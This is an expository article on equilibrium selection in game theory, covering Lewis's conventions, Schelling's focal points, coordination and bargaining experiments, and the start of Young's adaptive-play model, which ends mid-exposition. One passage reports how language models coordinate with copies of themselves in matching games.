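# Focal points, conventions and institutions in game theory: Schelling, Young and North on stability and change

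## Games with several equilibria and what makes an equilibrium stable

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of each person's choice depends on what others choose. Many of these situations have more than one outcome that can last. Traffic runs equally well on the left or the right, and one village may live by trust while its neighbour, with the same land and similar people, lives by suspicion. The economist Thomas Schelling asked in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people who cannot talk to each other settle on the same outcome out of several. The economist H. Peyton Young asked in "The Evolution of Conventions" (1993) how a whole population could arrive at one outcome by trial and error, without anyone choosing it. The economic historian Douglass North asked in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990) why societies hold on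 to rules that keep them poor.

### Driving on the left or the right

Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each must keep left or right. If they make the same choice, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. If they choose differently, they collide and each gets 0. Each cell in the table lists the first driver's payoff, then the second driver's.

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
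|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game: each player does best by matching what the other does, so several outcomes can hold. The usual test of whether an outcome holds comes from the mathematician John Nash. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. "Both keep left" passes, because a driver who alone moves to the right falls from 1 to 0, and "both keep right" passes for the same reason. Both equilibria are also strict, meaning that a lone departure always costs something. (In an equilibrium that is not strict, a player could wander off at no cost.)

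Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the standard argument for using Nash's test. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by acting against it, so they could not all go on believing it. In a game with a single equilibrium, this leaves only one possible prediction. In the driving game, it rules out the two collisions but leaves two equilibria, both drivers on the left or both on the right, so a driver who follows the reasoning still does not know which side to take.

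The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), grants that American drivers have a second reason to keep right, since the highway patrol punishes those who don't. But if he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would do so too, "highway patrol or no highway patrol". Fines, right-handedness and the position of the steering wheel make the payoffs slightly favour one side, but driving on the left and driving on the right are both still equilibria.

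### The friendly-or-aggressive game

People don't much care which side of the road everyone drives on. The problem is harder when one equilibrium is better than the other for everybody. Myerson illustrates this case with a small game in which two people meet and each independently decides whether to approach the other in a friendly or an aggressive way.

| | Player 2 friendly | Player 2 aggressive |
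|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 friendly** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **Player 1 aggressive** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

A player with a friendly partner earns 50 by being friendly and 40 by being aggressive. If the partner is aggressive, friendliness earns nothing and aggression earns 20. The best reply is always to match the partner, so mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both strict equilibria. The game is a version of the stag hunt, Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

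There is a third equilibrium, in which both players randomize. To find it, let *p* be the probability that the other player is friendly. The expected payoffs are:

- from being friendly: 50*p*
- from being aggressive: 40*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 20*p*

A player will randomize only if the two actions' expected payoffs are equal. Setting 50*p* = 20 + 20*p* gives *p* = 2/3. If each player is friendly with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing strategy, and each expects 33⅓. That is worse than mutual friendliness but better than mutual aggression, even though the players mismatch in four meetings out of nine.

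John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who tried to devise a rule that would select one equilibrium in every game, distinguished two ways in which an equilibrium can be the stronger candidate. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium. Here that is mutual friendliness, which gives each player 50, compared with 20 from mutual aggression. The risk-dominant equilibrium is safer when players are unsure what others will do. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and treats both choices as equally likely, expects 25 from friendliness (half of 50) and 30 from aggression (half of 40 plus half of 20), so aggression is risk-dominant.

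Harsanyi and Selten's general test compares how much a player loses by departing alone from each equilibrium. A player who abandons mutual friendliness loses 10, and one who abandons mutual aggression loses 20. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 100 for the friendly equilibrium and 400 for the aggressive one, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The game is useful because payoff dominance selects the friendly equilibrium while risk dominance selects the aggressive one. Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first in their 1988 book, but Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995.

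Lewis had made much the same point two decades before that book by asking how confident a player needs to be about what the other will do. In this game, friendliness is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to be friendly. To choose aggression, a player needs to be only a little over one-third confident that the other will be aggressive. Lewis treats the required confidence as a measure of how hard an equilibrium is to reach. In his extreme example, a millionaire offers to share his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10, but will keep whatever arrives if even one does not. Everyone would gain enormously if all paid, but Lewis would keep his $10.

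Some economists have proposed that theory should never predict an equilibrium that is worse for everybody than another one. In this game, that would leave only mutual friendliness. Myerson objects that the proposal would lead economists to overlook the cases that most need explaining. He imagines two islands whose inhabitants meet in pairs each day to play the game. On the first island people expect friendliness and earn 50, and on the second they expect aggression and earn 20. The islanders differ only in their expectations, not in their preferences, opportunities or powers of reasoning. An individual on the second island who is friendly cuts his own payoff from 20 to 0.

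Myerson concludes that only somebody whom the islanders accept as a leader or authority can move them to the better equilibrium. The game does not establish this. Its payoffs imply that one person acting alone will fail, but not whether a leader, a determined minority or a run of accidents might succeed. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, holds that norms typically evolve without direction from above, through experiment and adaptation.

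### Hume's rowers and Lewis's definition of a convention

The idea that people can keep to a pattern without having agreed on it is much older than game theory. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume described two men who row a boat in time without having promised each other anything, because each does better by keeping to the other's stroke. Hume thought that language, money and respect for other people's possessions came about in the same way. He believed that the rule about possessions gains force slowly, as people discover the inconvenience of breaking it. Young reads the passage as an early statement of his own programme that includes both equilibrium and learning.

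Lewis wanted to answer a puzzle about language. Words seem to have their meanings by convention, but the first speakers can hardly have held a meeting to agree on them. His solution was to define convention without any reference to agreement. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, a regularity R in the behaviour of a population, in some situation that keeps coming up, is a convention if these five conditions hold and it is common knowledge in the population that they do:

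1. Everyone follows R.
2. Everyone expects the others to follow it.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers universal conformity to R, provided that all but at most one person conform.
5. There is a rival regularity, impossible to combine with R, for which the same preference would hold if people were following that instead.

The fifth condition means that conventions are arbitrary, since keeping right is a convention only because keeping left would also have worked. The fourth condition is stronger than Nash equilibrium, which requires only that I would not gain by changing my own action. Lewis also requires that I not want *you* to change yours. Drivers easily meet this condition, since no one who keeps right wants oncoming drivers to switch to the left.

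Mutual aggression does not meet the fifth condition. An aggressive player earns 20 against another aggressor and would earn 40 if the other turned friendly, so each would be glad if the other stopped being aggressive. Lewis discusses a similar case, a social circle in which people dress like the majority but would enjoy having a few badly dressed guests to sneer at, and he denies that their way of dressing is a convention. By the same reasoning, mutual aggression isn't a convention. Mutual friendliness isn't one either, because its only alternative fails the fifth condition.

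The philosopher Seumas Miller uses the stag hunt to press this difficulty. He argues that hunting stag looks like a good convention even though hunting hare could not be one on Lewis's definition, so Lewis must be wrong to require that a convention have an alternative that could also be a convention. Lewis himself had counted hare-hunting as a convention. In his version of the story, a hare-hunter is no worse off if someone else also hunts hare, which was enough for the test he used at that point in the book. This reasoning does not work with Myerson's payoffs, because an aggressor gains from having a friendly partner.

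Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, defines a convention more loosely than Lewis does, as an equilibrium that everyone expects in an interaction with more than one equilibrium. Mutual aggression on the poor island is a convention in this sense. Lewis's definition would exclude it, so Young's is more useful for studying why bad arrangements last.

Common knowledge is also required. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows it, so the students have only mutual knowledge. Once one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that each knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end.

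The difference matters in the friendly-or-aggressive game. Suppose both players would much rather be friendly, and each knows that the other would too. Player 1 may still suspect that player 2 doubts him. If he thinks she doubts him enough to choose aggression to protect herself, he should choose aggression as well, and they lose the outcome both wanted.

Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, points out that common knowledge in Lewis's account is an endless chain of reasons to believe, rather than of beliefs people actually hold. The chain starts from a public state of affairs, such as American drivers' long experience of traffic keeping right. Everyone has reason to believe that this state of affairs holds. It also gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it holds, and that drivers will keep right. If people can also assume that they share background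 information and draw the same inferences from it, the chain can be extended to any length. People may think through only the first few steps, and Lewis doubted that we often get past the fourth. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what people have reason to believe may be false.

Tyler Burge objected even to this weaker requirement. He imagined an isolated people whose religion teaches that theirs is the only possible language. Because they do not know that there is an alternative, their language does not meet Lewis's definition of a convention, yet it is surely conventional. Young's models do not require common knowledge at all. His players know only their own experience and a sample of other people's, and they can still end up with a convention.

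### Four questions about stability

Calling an equilibrium "stable" can answer any of four different questions, and the answers are not all the same for the friendly-or-aggressive game.

All three equilibria meet Nash's condition that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player who does so loses in either of the two matching equilibria, but neither gains nor loses in the randomized one.

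Biologists needed something stronger, because a mutation that costs nothing can spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) has a simple illustration. Two players get 2 each if both choose the first of two actions, and 1 each in every other case. "Everyone chooses the second action" is a Nash equilibrium, since a lone deviant still gets 1. But as soon as two deviants meet each other they get 2, and from then on their kind does better than the rest. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a test that rules such cases out. Write π(*x* | *y*) for the payoff from playing *x* against *y*. A strategy *s* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy *m*, one of the following is true:

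- π(*s* | *s*) > π(*m* | *s*), so that deviants do worse against the established population; or
- π(*s* | *s*) = π(*m* | *s*) and π(*s* | *m*) > π(*m* | *m*), so that deviants do equally well against the population but worse against each other.

A strict equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy always satisfies the first condition, so friendliness and aggression are both evolutionarily stable. The randomized equilibrium is not, because people who are always friendly do as well against randomizers as randomizers do against each other, and they earn 50 when they meet each other, while a randomizer who meets them averages 46⅔. Randomized equilibria are typically unstable in this way when players gain by matching each other. In the hawk-dove game, by contrast, two animals contest a resource and it is best to fight only if the other will back down, so a mixture of fighting and retreating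 is evolutionarily stable.

Equivalently, a strategy passes the test if it has an invasion barrier, a share of deviants below which the established strategy still earns more. As found earlier, friendliness earns more when over two-thirds of the people one meets are friendly. The barrier is therefore one-third aggressors in a friendly population and two-thirds friendly newcomers in an aggressive one, so the aggressive equilibrium is twice as hard to invade even though it is the worse of the two.

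A barrier measures how big a disturbance has to be, but not how often disturbances occur. If people keep making occasional mistakes indefinitely, enough mistakes will eventually coincide to carry the population over either barrier. The third question is where the population spends its time in the long run as mistakes become very rare. Young calls the states that keep a positive probability in that limit stochastically stable.

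The fourth question is whether a whole set of permitted actions is stable, meaning that nobody who expects the others to stay inside the set has a reason to leave it. A rule may forbid some actions and let people vary among the rest, so there may be no single pattern of behaviour to test. Game theorists call a set that contains every best reply to play within it a curb set.

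## How a focal point selects an equilibrium

The two drivers on the narrow road both want to keep to the same side, but their payoffs give them no reason to prefer one side to the other. Schelling thought that people in this position look for a feature of the situation, beyond the payoffs, that singles out one equilibrium and that each can count on the other to notice. A focal point is an outcome that players expect each other to choose because it stands out to all of them.

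### Schelling's argument

In Schelling's best-known example, you have to decide where to go to meet somebody in New York City when you have not arranged a place and cannot get in touch.

When two people try to meet in a city without communicating, every spot is an equilibrium, because each would go wherever they knew the other would be. Predicting where the other person would go if he were alone doesn't help, because he is also trying to predict where his partner will go. They need a place that both would think of and expect each other to think of. In Schelling's words, a focal point guides each person's expectation of "what the other expects him to be expected to do". More than half of Schelling's respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon when he asked what time they would go. Going to Grand Central is an ordinary best reply for someone who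 expects the other person to be there.

Grand Central has no special merit as a meeting place. Schelling suspected that his respondents chose it because they came from New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains ran there. A cue works if the players share it, whatever its origin, so a precedent or a leader's announcement can also select an equilibrium.

Schelling informally surveyed a few dozen people, called the sample unscientific, and paid nobody for matching. When he asked them to call heads or tails to match a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails, so two of them picked at random would have matched about 75% of the time. But he had no comparison group of people who were simply asked to name a side of a coin, and perhaps most people would have said "heads" even without trying to match anyone.

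How strong a cue must be depends on the game. A driver needs only a cue that makes others slightly more likely to choose one side of the road than the other. In the friendly-or-aggressive game, a player must be two-thirds sure of a friendly partner before choosing to be friendly, so a cue that makes the player 60% sure is too weak. Cues also conflict in this game, since the payoffs of 50 each draw attention to friendliness while a history of quarrels draws attention to aggression.

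Schelling believed that focal points also settle disputes. In an example that Isoni, Sugden and Zheng recount in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (2020), two army commanders each want to stop their advance without a costly battle, but they cannot talk. A river or a ridge is an obvious place to stop, though it may leave one army with more or better land than the other. Schelling argued that the commander who does worse still has to accept that line, because it is the only one both sides expect.

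Myerson illustrates this kind of submission with a game about ownership. Two people stand near a valuable object, and each decides whether to claim it. A lone claimant gets 99. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. Anyone who defers gets 0. In one equilibrium player 1 claims and player 2 defers, and in another they do the reverse. If both players share an idea of justice by which the object belongs to player 1, then player 2 would lose 1 by claiming it and get 0 by deferring, however selfish she is and however unfair she finds the idea. Without a shared idea of justice, the players may end up in a third equilibrium in which each claims with probability 99% and expects to gain nothing, because they nearly always fight.

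Real bargainers can usually talk, but Schelling argued that focal points guide them too. Suppose the talks have a deadline. At the last moment there is no time for another reply, so the two sides must again choose without communicating, and a focal point will guide their choice. Both can foresee that outcome, so neither should accept anything worse beforehand.

### The dispute with Harsanyi

In 1961 Harsanyi proposed as a postulate that rational behaviour in a game should depend only on the payoffs, which rules out cues such as station buildings, rivers and the names of the options. He and Selten later developed a rule for selecting equilibria that follows this postulate. The postulate is attractive because a theorist who lets any shared cue count must learn a good deal about the players' culture before predicting anything.

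In a pure matching game, however, players who follow the postulate can only guess. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. Suppose that there are *n* options, that both players get 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise, and that neither player may treat an option differently because of its name. The only strategy that treats all the options alike is to choose each with probability 1/*n*, and two players who do this match with probability 1/*n*. Two drivers choosing a side of the road would collide half the time, and two people choosing among ten meeting places would miss each other nine times out of ten. Players can match much more often if they use the options' labels.

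Besides pointing to his respondents' success, Schelling replied that any selection theory is self-enforcing once people generally accept it, at least in the theorist's imagined world. If everybody accepts Harsanyi and Selten's rule and expects everybody else to follow it, each player's best reply is to play the equilibrium that the rule selects, and the theory appears correct. But the same would hold for a rule that selected whichever equilibrium came first alphabetically. The fact that rational players could follow Harsanyi and Selten's rule therefore does not show that rationality requires it.

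Payoff dominance and risk dominance both depend only on payoffs, but they select different equilibria in the friendly-or-aggressive game. A defender of Harsanyi could argue that payoffs are special because they are the one thing the players of any game must know about. Even so, players who relied only on payoffs would still need to know which rule the others were following, and a focal point can resolve that kind of uncertainty.

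Myerson thinks there is something political about equilibrium selection, because anyone who tries to get real players to adopt a selection rule is trying to coordinate their expectations, as a leader does. He compares Harsanyi and Selten's project with Thomas Hobbes's attempt to found politics on natural law, and Schelling's reply with Hume's remark that general opinion may be the only standard in questions of morals. The dispute was also useful because it prompted Harsanyi to promise, in a 1961 footnote responding to Schelling's criticism, to extend his theory to games without binding agreements. This was his first published sign of interest in such games.

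### Why salience gives a reason to act

Schelling's argument has a gap at its first step, from an option's prominence to a reason for choosing it. Suppose that Ann and Bob win a prize if they both call heads or both call tails. Heads is more prominent, and they both know it. Ann has a reason to call heads if Bob will, but Bob, if he reasons as she does, will call heads only if he expects her to. Her reasoning therefore depends on what she should do, which is what she was trying to work out. Adding more layers, so that Bob expects Ann to expect him to call heads, raises the same question. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1989 that rational players could therefore recognise a salient option and still have no reason to choose it.

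One answer is a level-*k* model, in which the regress of expectations stops at a level-0 player, who picks whatever appeals to him without thinking about the other player. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. If somewhat more than half of level-0 players would say "heads", then level 1 should call heads, and so should every level above it. Lewis had suggested something similar in *Convention*, where people may pick the salient option as a last resort, or may merely expect each other to do so.

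The weakness of this answer is that it depends entirely on the habit of an unreflective, level-0 player. Each player also has to believe that the other thinks one step less than he does. When researchers estimate the levels from experiments, they usually find almost nobody at level 0, so the unreflective player exists mainly as a belief that other players hold.

The strongest evidence for level-*k* reasoning comes from a game in which the players have no common interest. Ariel Rubinstein and Amos Tversky asked people to hide a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A, and asked others to find it. Hiders should choose every box equally often, which would hold seekers to a 25% success rate. But 37% of hiders chose the inconspicuous A in the third position, and 46% of seekers looked there, so seekers won 32% of the time. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri explained the pattern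 by assuming that a level-0 player favours the B and the two end boxes. A level-1 hider avoids those boxes and chooses the third, and a level-2 seeker expects this and looks there. So people use labels to predict what an opponent will do, even when their interests conflict.

Another explanation starts from how players describe their options. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, asked pairs of students to choose the same item from a set such as James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin. A player who sees only three names can do no better than pick one at random, which matches a similar partner one time in three. A player who sees two American presidents and a Chinese city can also choose by category. If both players pick a president, they match half the time, and if both pick the city, they always match. On this view, which Bacharach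 developed, the labels turn a game with three equally good equilibria into one with a best equilibrium.

Suppose Ann and Bob get £11 each if both choose the first option, £10 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. Choosing the second option seems absurd. But Ann should choose the first only if Bob will, and Bob is in the same position, so a player who looks only for the best reply to the other's choice cannot rule out the £10 equilibrium. Something else must explain why people choose the better one.

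Sugden and Bacharach's explanation is team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what Bob will do?" She looks for the rule that would serve her and Bob best if both followed it, and then does her part. This avoids the regress because she does not derive her choice from a prediction about Bob. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, point out that Schelling often wrote of a "meeting of minds", which fits team reasoning better than it fits a calculation about a thoughtless opponent.

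One objection is that Ann cannot be sure that Bob is thinking as a member of the team. Bacharach replied that people reason this way when they identify with the group, which is more likely when they have common interests, belong to the same social group or have been hearing the word "we". This makes team reasoning a psychological claim about when people think as team members, and it suggests that they do so less as their interests diverge.

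Team reasoning and level-*k* reasoning lead to opposite actions in the friendly-or-aggressive game. Team reasoners are friendly, because mutual friendliness is better for both players. A level-1 player who thinks that unreflective, level-0 players are equally likely to do either chooses the safer action, aggression. Players at higher levels expect aggression and respond in kind. Level-*k* reasoning therefore leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, while team reasoning leads to the payoff-dominant one. Level-*k* players would be friendly only if they believed that more than two-thirds of level-0 players are friendly.

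### Experiments in which players only want to match

Schelling's surveys lacked a comparison group, which Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden supplied in an experiment published in 1994. They asked some people simply to pick an answer to an open question, and rewarded others for giving the same answer as an unseen partner. The people rewarded for matching agreed more often, whereas the two groups would have answered alike if people said "heads" only out of habit.

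An answer has primary salience if people favour it without any incentive. It has secondary salience if people choose it because they expect others to favour it. It has Schelling salience if people choose it because some rule singles it out, whether or not anyone favours it.

Ballestero and colleagues adapted the design in November 2025 for 301 people in the United States. The twelve questions asked for things such as a city, a flower or a positive number, and participants could earn a $1 bonus. The researchers measured success by the agreement rate, the probability that two randomly drawn people give the same answer. Each answer given by *m* of *N* people contributes (*m*/*N*) × (*m* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and the rate is the sum of these contributions.

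People who simply picked an answer agreed 14% of the time, and people with an incentive to match agreed 31%. In groups of fifty, the incentive reduced the average number of different answers from about 32 to about 11. Habit alone accounts for a little under half of the agreement, and the rest comes from people thinking about each other. But with so many possible answers, two strangers who were trying to match still usually failed.

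Ballestero and colleagues also put the questions to sixteen language models, pairing each with a separate copy of itself. The models agreed 58% of the time when picking freely and 72% when told to match. When asked to pick a positive number, they answered "one" about 6% of the time, making it their fourth most common choice. When they had to match, 79% of their answers were "one". A level-1 player who expected level 0 to behave like the models in the picking condition would instead have chosen the most common pick from that condition. The models evidently chose a number that was arguably unique, and two-fifths of Schelling's respondents also chose "one".

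Shared salience hurts players when they need to choose different things. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded people for avoiding each other's answers, agreement fell to 4%, but copies of the same language model still gave the same answer 27% of the time.

In 2010 Nicholas Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested whether people used team reasoning or level-*k* reasoning. They offered Dutch participants a choice of Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, where Mannheim is the only city that isn't a capital. When guessing what someone else would pick for no particular reason, 17% said Mannheim, but 44% chose it when they wanted to match, which looks like team reasoning. English participants had a similar list with Calais as the odd one out, but they converged on Paris. 51% guessed that another person would pick Paris and 61% chose it in order to match, as one would expect from level-*k*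 reasoning. The researchers were impressed that each group had found a method that worked.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich are more skeptical. In their game of presidents and cities, they paid students in San Diego $5 for a match. Everyone shuffled the options on cards so that players couldn't match by choosing the first in the list. When the options were two obscure presidents and Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, and a random pair would have matched about 47% of the time. When the researchers replaced all three with famous ones (Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai), only 38% chose the city and the matching rate fell to about 33%, no better than chance. With the two famous presidents and Tianjin, 22% chose the city.

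The students could see which item was different. When Gneezy and Rottenstreich told another group to choose the item that someone else had thought different from the rest, 92% chose Shanghai and 80% chose Tianjin from the sets with Lincoln and Washington. But those who were only told to match seem to have been distracted by the presidents' fame, which could not help them coordinate because both presidents were equally famous. The framing account is right that a good description can make a matching problem easy, but players do not always think to use the description they have.

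### Experiments in which players want different outcomes

In all these games the players don't care which answer they agree on, but Schelling's commanders do, and so do most people who bargain. The simplest game with such preferences is the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to match but each prefers a different match.

In 2008, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich showed that a small conflict of interest can make a focal point much less effective. They began with a hypothetical question, reprinted in the *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*, which asked people to imagine playing with a University of Chicago student and choosing between two buildings. One was the Sears Tower, then the most famous skyscraper in the city, and the other was the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When both players would earn 100 from meeting at either building, 90% chose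 the Sears Tower, enough for a random pair to meet 82% of the time. When one player would instead earn 101 at the Sears Tower and the other would earn 101 at the AT&T Building, only about 60% chose the tower, and the meeting rate fell to about 52%.

They repeated the test for real money, with options called X and Y. The first payoff in each pair goes to player 1.

| Payoffs if both choose X | Payoffs if both choose Y | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance of a match |
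|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to push players' coordination rate below the 50% they would have achieved by tossing coins. With that difference, most players on both sides chose the option their partner preferred, whereas with a difference of a dollar or more, most chose the option they preferred themselves.

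Crawford and colleagues explain the reversal with a level-*k* model in which a level-0 player leans towards his own favourite outcome and pays attention to the labels only if the payoffs are equal. Let *q* be the probability that a level-0 player chooses his favourite. A level-1 player who gives way to him expects 5*q*, and one who holds out for his own favourite expects 5.10(1 − *q*), so giving way is better if *q* is above 0.505. When the better payoff is $6, this threshold rises to about 0.545. If *q* lies between the two thresholds, level-1 players give way when the payoffs differ by ten cents and hold out when they differ by a dollar, while level-2 players do the opposite. With *q* in this range and a population of 70% level-1 and 30% level-2 players, the model's predictions are within ten percentage points of the observed choice rates in all three unequal games.

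That is a good fit, but it depends on setting *q* within a very narrow range, and the assumption that labels have no effect once payoffs differ is too strong. The clearest evidence comes from two games by Marco Faillo, Alessandra Smerilli and Sugden that Isoni and colleagues describe. In both, players had three ways to match. The first two paid (10, 9) and (9, 10), so each player had a favourite. When the third paid (9, 9), 69% chose it, although the level-*k* account predicts that nobody above level 0 would. When it paid (9, 8), it was still the only option without a mirror image, so players could have used it to coordinate, but fewer than 6% chose it. Team reasoning can explain the first result but not the second.

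People may well switch between team reasoning and level-*k* reasoning. Jonas van Elten and Stefan Penczynski looked directly at how people reasoned in coordination games and found more team reasoning when players only wanted to match, and more level-*k* reasoning in the battle of the sexes.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) repeated the X and Y games with payoffs from a tenth to three times the original amounts. Larger sums led more people to coordinate on the salient label when the two players' payoffs were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal.

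#### Labels that tell players who gets what

The letters X and Y have nothing to do with either player, whereas a river between two armies separates one side's land from the other's. In 2013, Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Sugden and Kei Tsutsui designed a game in which location can similarly link objects to players. Two players sit at opposite ends of a grid that holds two discs worth money. Each privately claims whichever discs he wants. If both claim the same disc, both get nothing. Otherwise, they keep what they claimed. In some games one disc lies nearer to each player, which suggests that each should take the near one. In the control games both discs lie halfway between them.

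The survey by Isoni and colleagues gives the results as the share of the available money that the players' claims would have earned on average:

| Values of the two discs | One disc nearer to each player | Both discs halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

A small conflict of interest only weakens the cue here, whereas it destroyed the cue with X and Y. Once one disc is worth ten times as much as the other, nearness makes no reliable difference.

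Unequal discs leave one player with less than the other and also make the players disagree about which outcome is better. The "pizza night" game of Isoni and colleagues separates these two effects. A husband and wife have to meet at one of two pizza restaurants, and she will enjoy the meal more than he will at either one. Their payoffs are unequal, but they have no conflict over where to go. Players agreed more often in this game than in the battle of the sexes, even when one stood to get 17 and the other 4, though less often than when their payoffs were equal. Conflict of interest therefore hinders agreement more than inequality does.

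Cues about the players themselves may be more reliable. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, two players could coordinate in either of two ways, each of which gave one player 600 points and the other 200. Pairs reached the outcome that favoured the "row" player in only 19% of cases. The figure rose to 62% when the researchers announced that the row player would move first, even though they still hid that player's move from the other. The announcement changed neither the payoffs nor what either player knew about the other's move. Isoni and colleagues suggest that such a cue may work better because it directly identifies who should get more, but they regard the question as open.

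Such cues need not be fair. Håkan Holm found in Sweden that both men and women held out for their own preferred outcome more often when they knew their partner was a woman. This helped men and women coordinate with each other, to the women's disadvantage, and made it harder for two women to coordinate.

Players also compromise between cues. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden had pairs divide £10 that they could collect only by pooling four aces, and varied how many aces each player held. When each had two aces, 95% asked for £5. Among players with three aces, about half asked for £5, 12% asked for £7.50, in proportion to their aces, and 24% asked for £6, a round number between the two. Many people like to be fair, so it is hard to say how much of the appeal of equal division comes from coordination. Experimenters therefore prefer to study labels, which hardly anyone cares about for their own sake.

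#### Hiding the payoffs

Laboratory games may exaggerate the problem. Elsewhere, people seldom know exactly what an agreement is worth to the other side, and players who can't see a conflict might find it easier to follow a cue. Isoni and colleagues tested this with 118 students, using a version of the disc game in which a disc could be worth different amounts to the two players. In one condition, the players knew all the values. In another, each knew only their own. In a third, they knew the two possible values but not which disc had which. The table shows how often the claims of two randomly matched players were compatible.

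| What players knew | Gap between the two values | One disc nearer to each player | Both discs halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values equal for both players | None | 80% | 48% |
| All values, with a conflict of interest | £1 | 58% | 47% |
| All values, with a conflict of interest | About £10 | 52% | 47% |
| Only their own values | £1 | 52% | 48% |
| Only their own values | About £10 | 51% | 47% |
| Neither player's values | £1 | 64% | 50% |
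| Neither player's values | About £10 | 62% | 46% |

Players who knew only their own values did no better than players in an open conflict, and with a gap of £1 they did significantly worse. The researchers had expected them to do better. Knowing which disc was worth more to them didn't help players coordinate, since their partners couldn't see this information, but players acted on it anyway. With the larger gap, 82% of those who claimed a single disc took the one worth more to them.

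Players who knew neither side's values could coordinate only by nearness. The researchers' model implied that they should coordinate as well as players with equal discs, but they did much worse. Even the possibility of a conflict seems to deter some people from using the focal point, which weakens the idea that vagueness about payoffs keeps focal points effective in real disputes.

#### Bargaining with communication

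Schelling's argument from the deadline implies that the same cues should still decide the outcome when people can talk. In 2014 Isoni and colleagues, who designed the disc game, let players see each other's claims and change them for 90 seconds, so they could make offers and counter-offers. They report that players first made sure that no money went unclaimed, then made the division as equal as they could. Nearness affected who got the larger share only when several divisions were equally good by both standards.

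The river would therefore help the two commanders less than Schelling supposed. If they could not talk, it would help as long as the land on either side was of nearly equal value, but very little if one bank was worth far more than the other. If they could talk, they would probably look first for an equal division and use the river only to settle whatever an equal division left unsettled.

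## How repeated play settles into a convention: Young's model

Focal points help two people who must coordinate at once and don't know how others have done it. People who drive, trade or marry have usually seen or heard what others did. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, modelled a population whose members know a little about recent behaviour, respond sensibly to it and occasionally make mistakes. They need no common knowledge, and when mistakes are very rare they typically play a single equilibrium almost all of the time.

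### The rules of adaptive play

Young calls the process adaptive play. It has one class of people for each role in the game, so suppose that buyers and sellers in a market play the friendly-or-aggressive game. Every period goes as follows:

1. One buyer and one seller, picked at random, meet to play.
2. Each of them separately hears about a random sample of *s* plays out of the last *m*.
3. Each expects the other to behave as people in the other's role did in that sample, and chooses the best reply. If both actions are equally good, the player picks either one at random.
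4. With a small probability ε, a player ignores the sample and picks an action at random.
5. The new play joins the record, and the oldest one drops out.

Suppose the record is 36 plays long and the sample is 12 plays. A buyer who hears of nine friendly sellers and three aggressive ones expects a payoff of 37.5 from being friendly and 35 from being aggressive, so he is friendly. If he hears of seven friendly sellers and five aggressive ones, he expects about 29 from being friendly and 32 from being aggressive, so he is aggressive.

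The players respond sensibly to what they know, but they never consider what the other player expects of them or try to influence what later players will do. According to Young's 2015 review, the random choices in step 4 can represent inattention, experiments, odd beliefs or payoffs that the model leaves out.

The next play depends only on the current record of 36 plays and on chance. Mathematicians call such a process a Markov chain, and the possible records are its states.

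### Why play settles down when nobody errs

Suppose first that ε is zero. If the last 36 plays were all mutually friendly, every sample contains only friendly partners, so the next play and every play after it will be friendly too. Young defines a convention in this model as a state that the process can never leave. Bokrantz (2010) explains in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* that the only such states are those in which people have played the same strict equilibrium *m* times in a row. The friendly-or-aggressive game has two such states.

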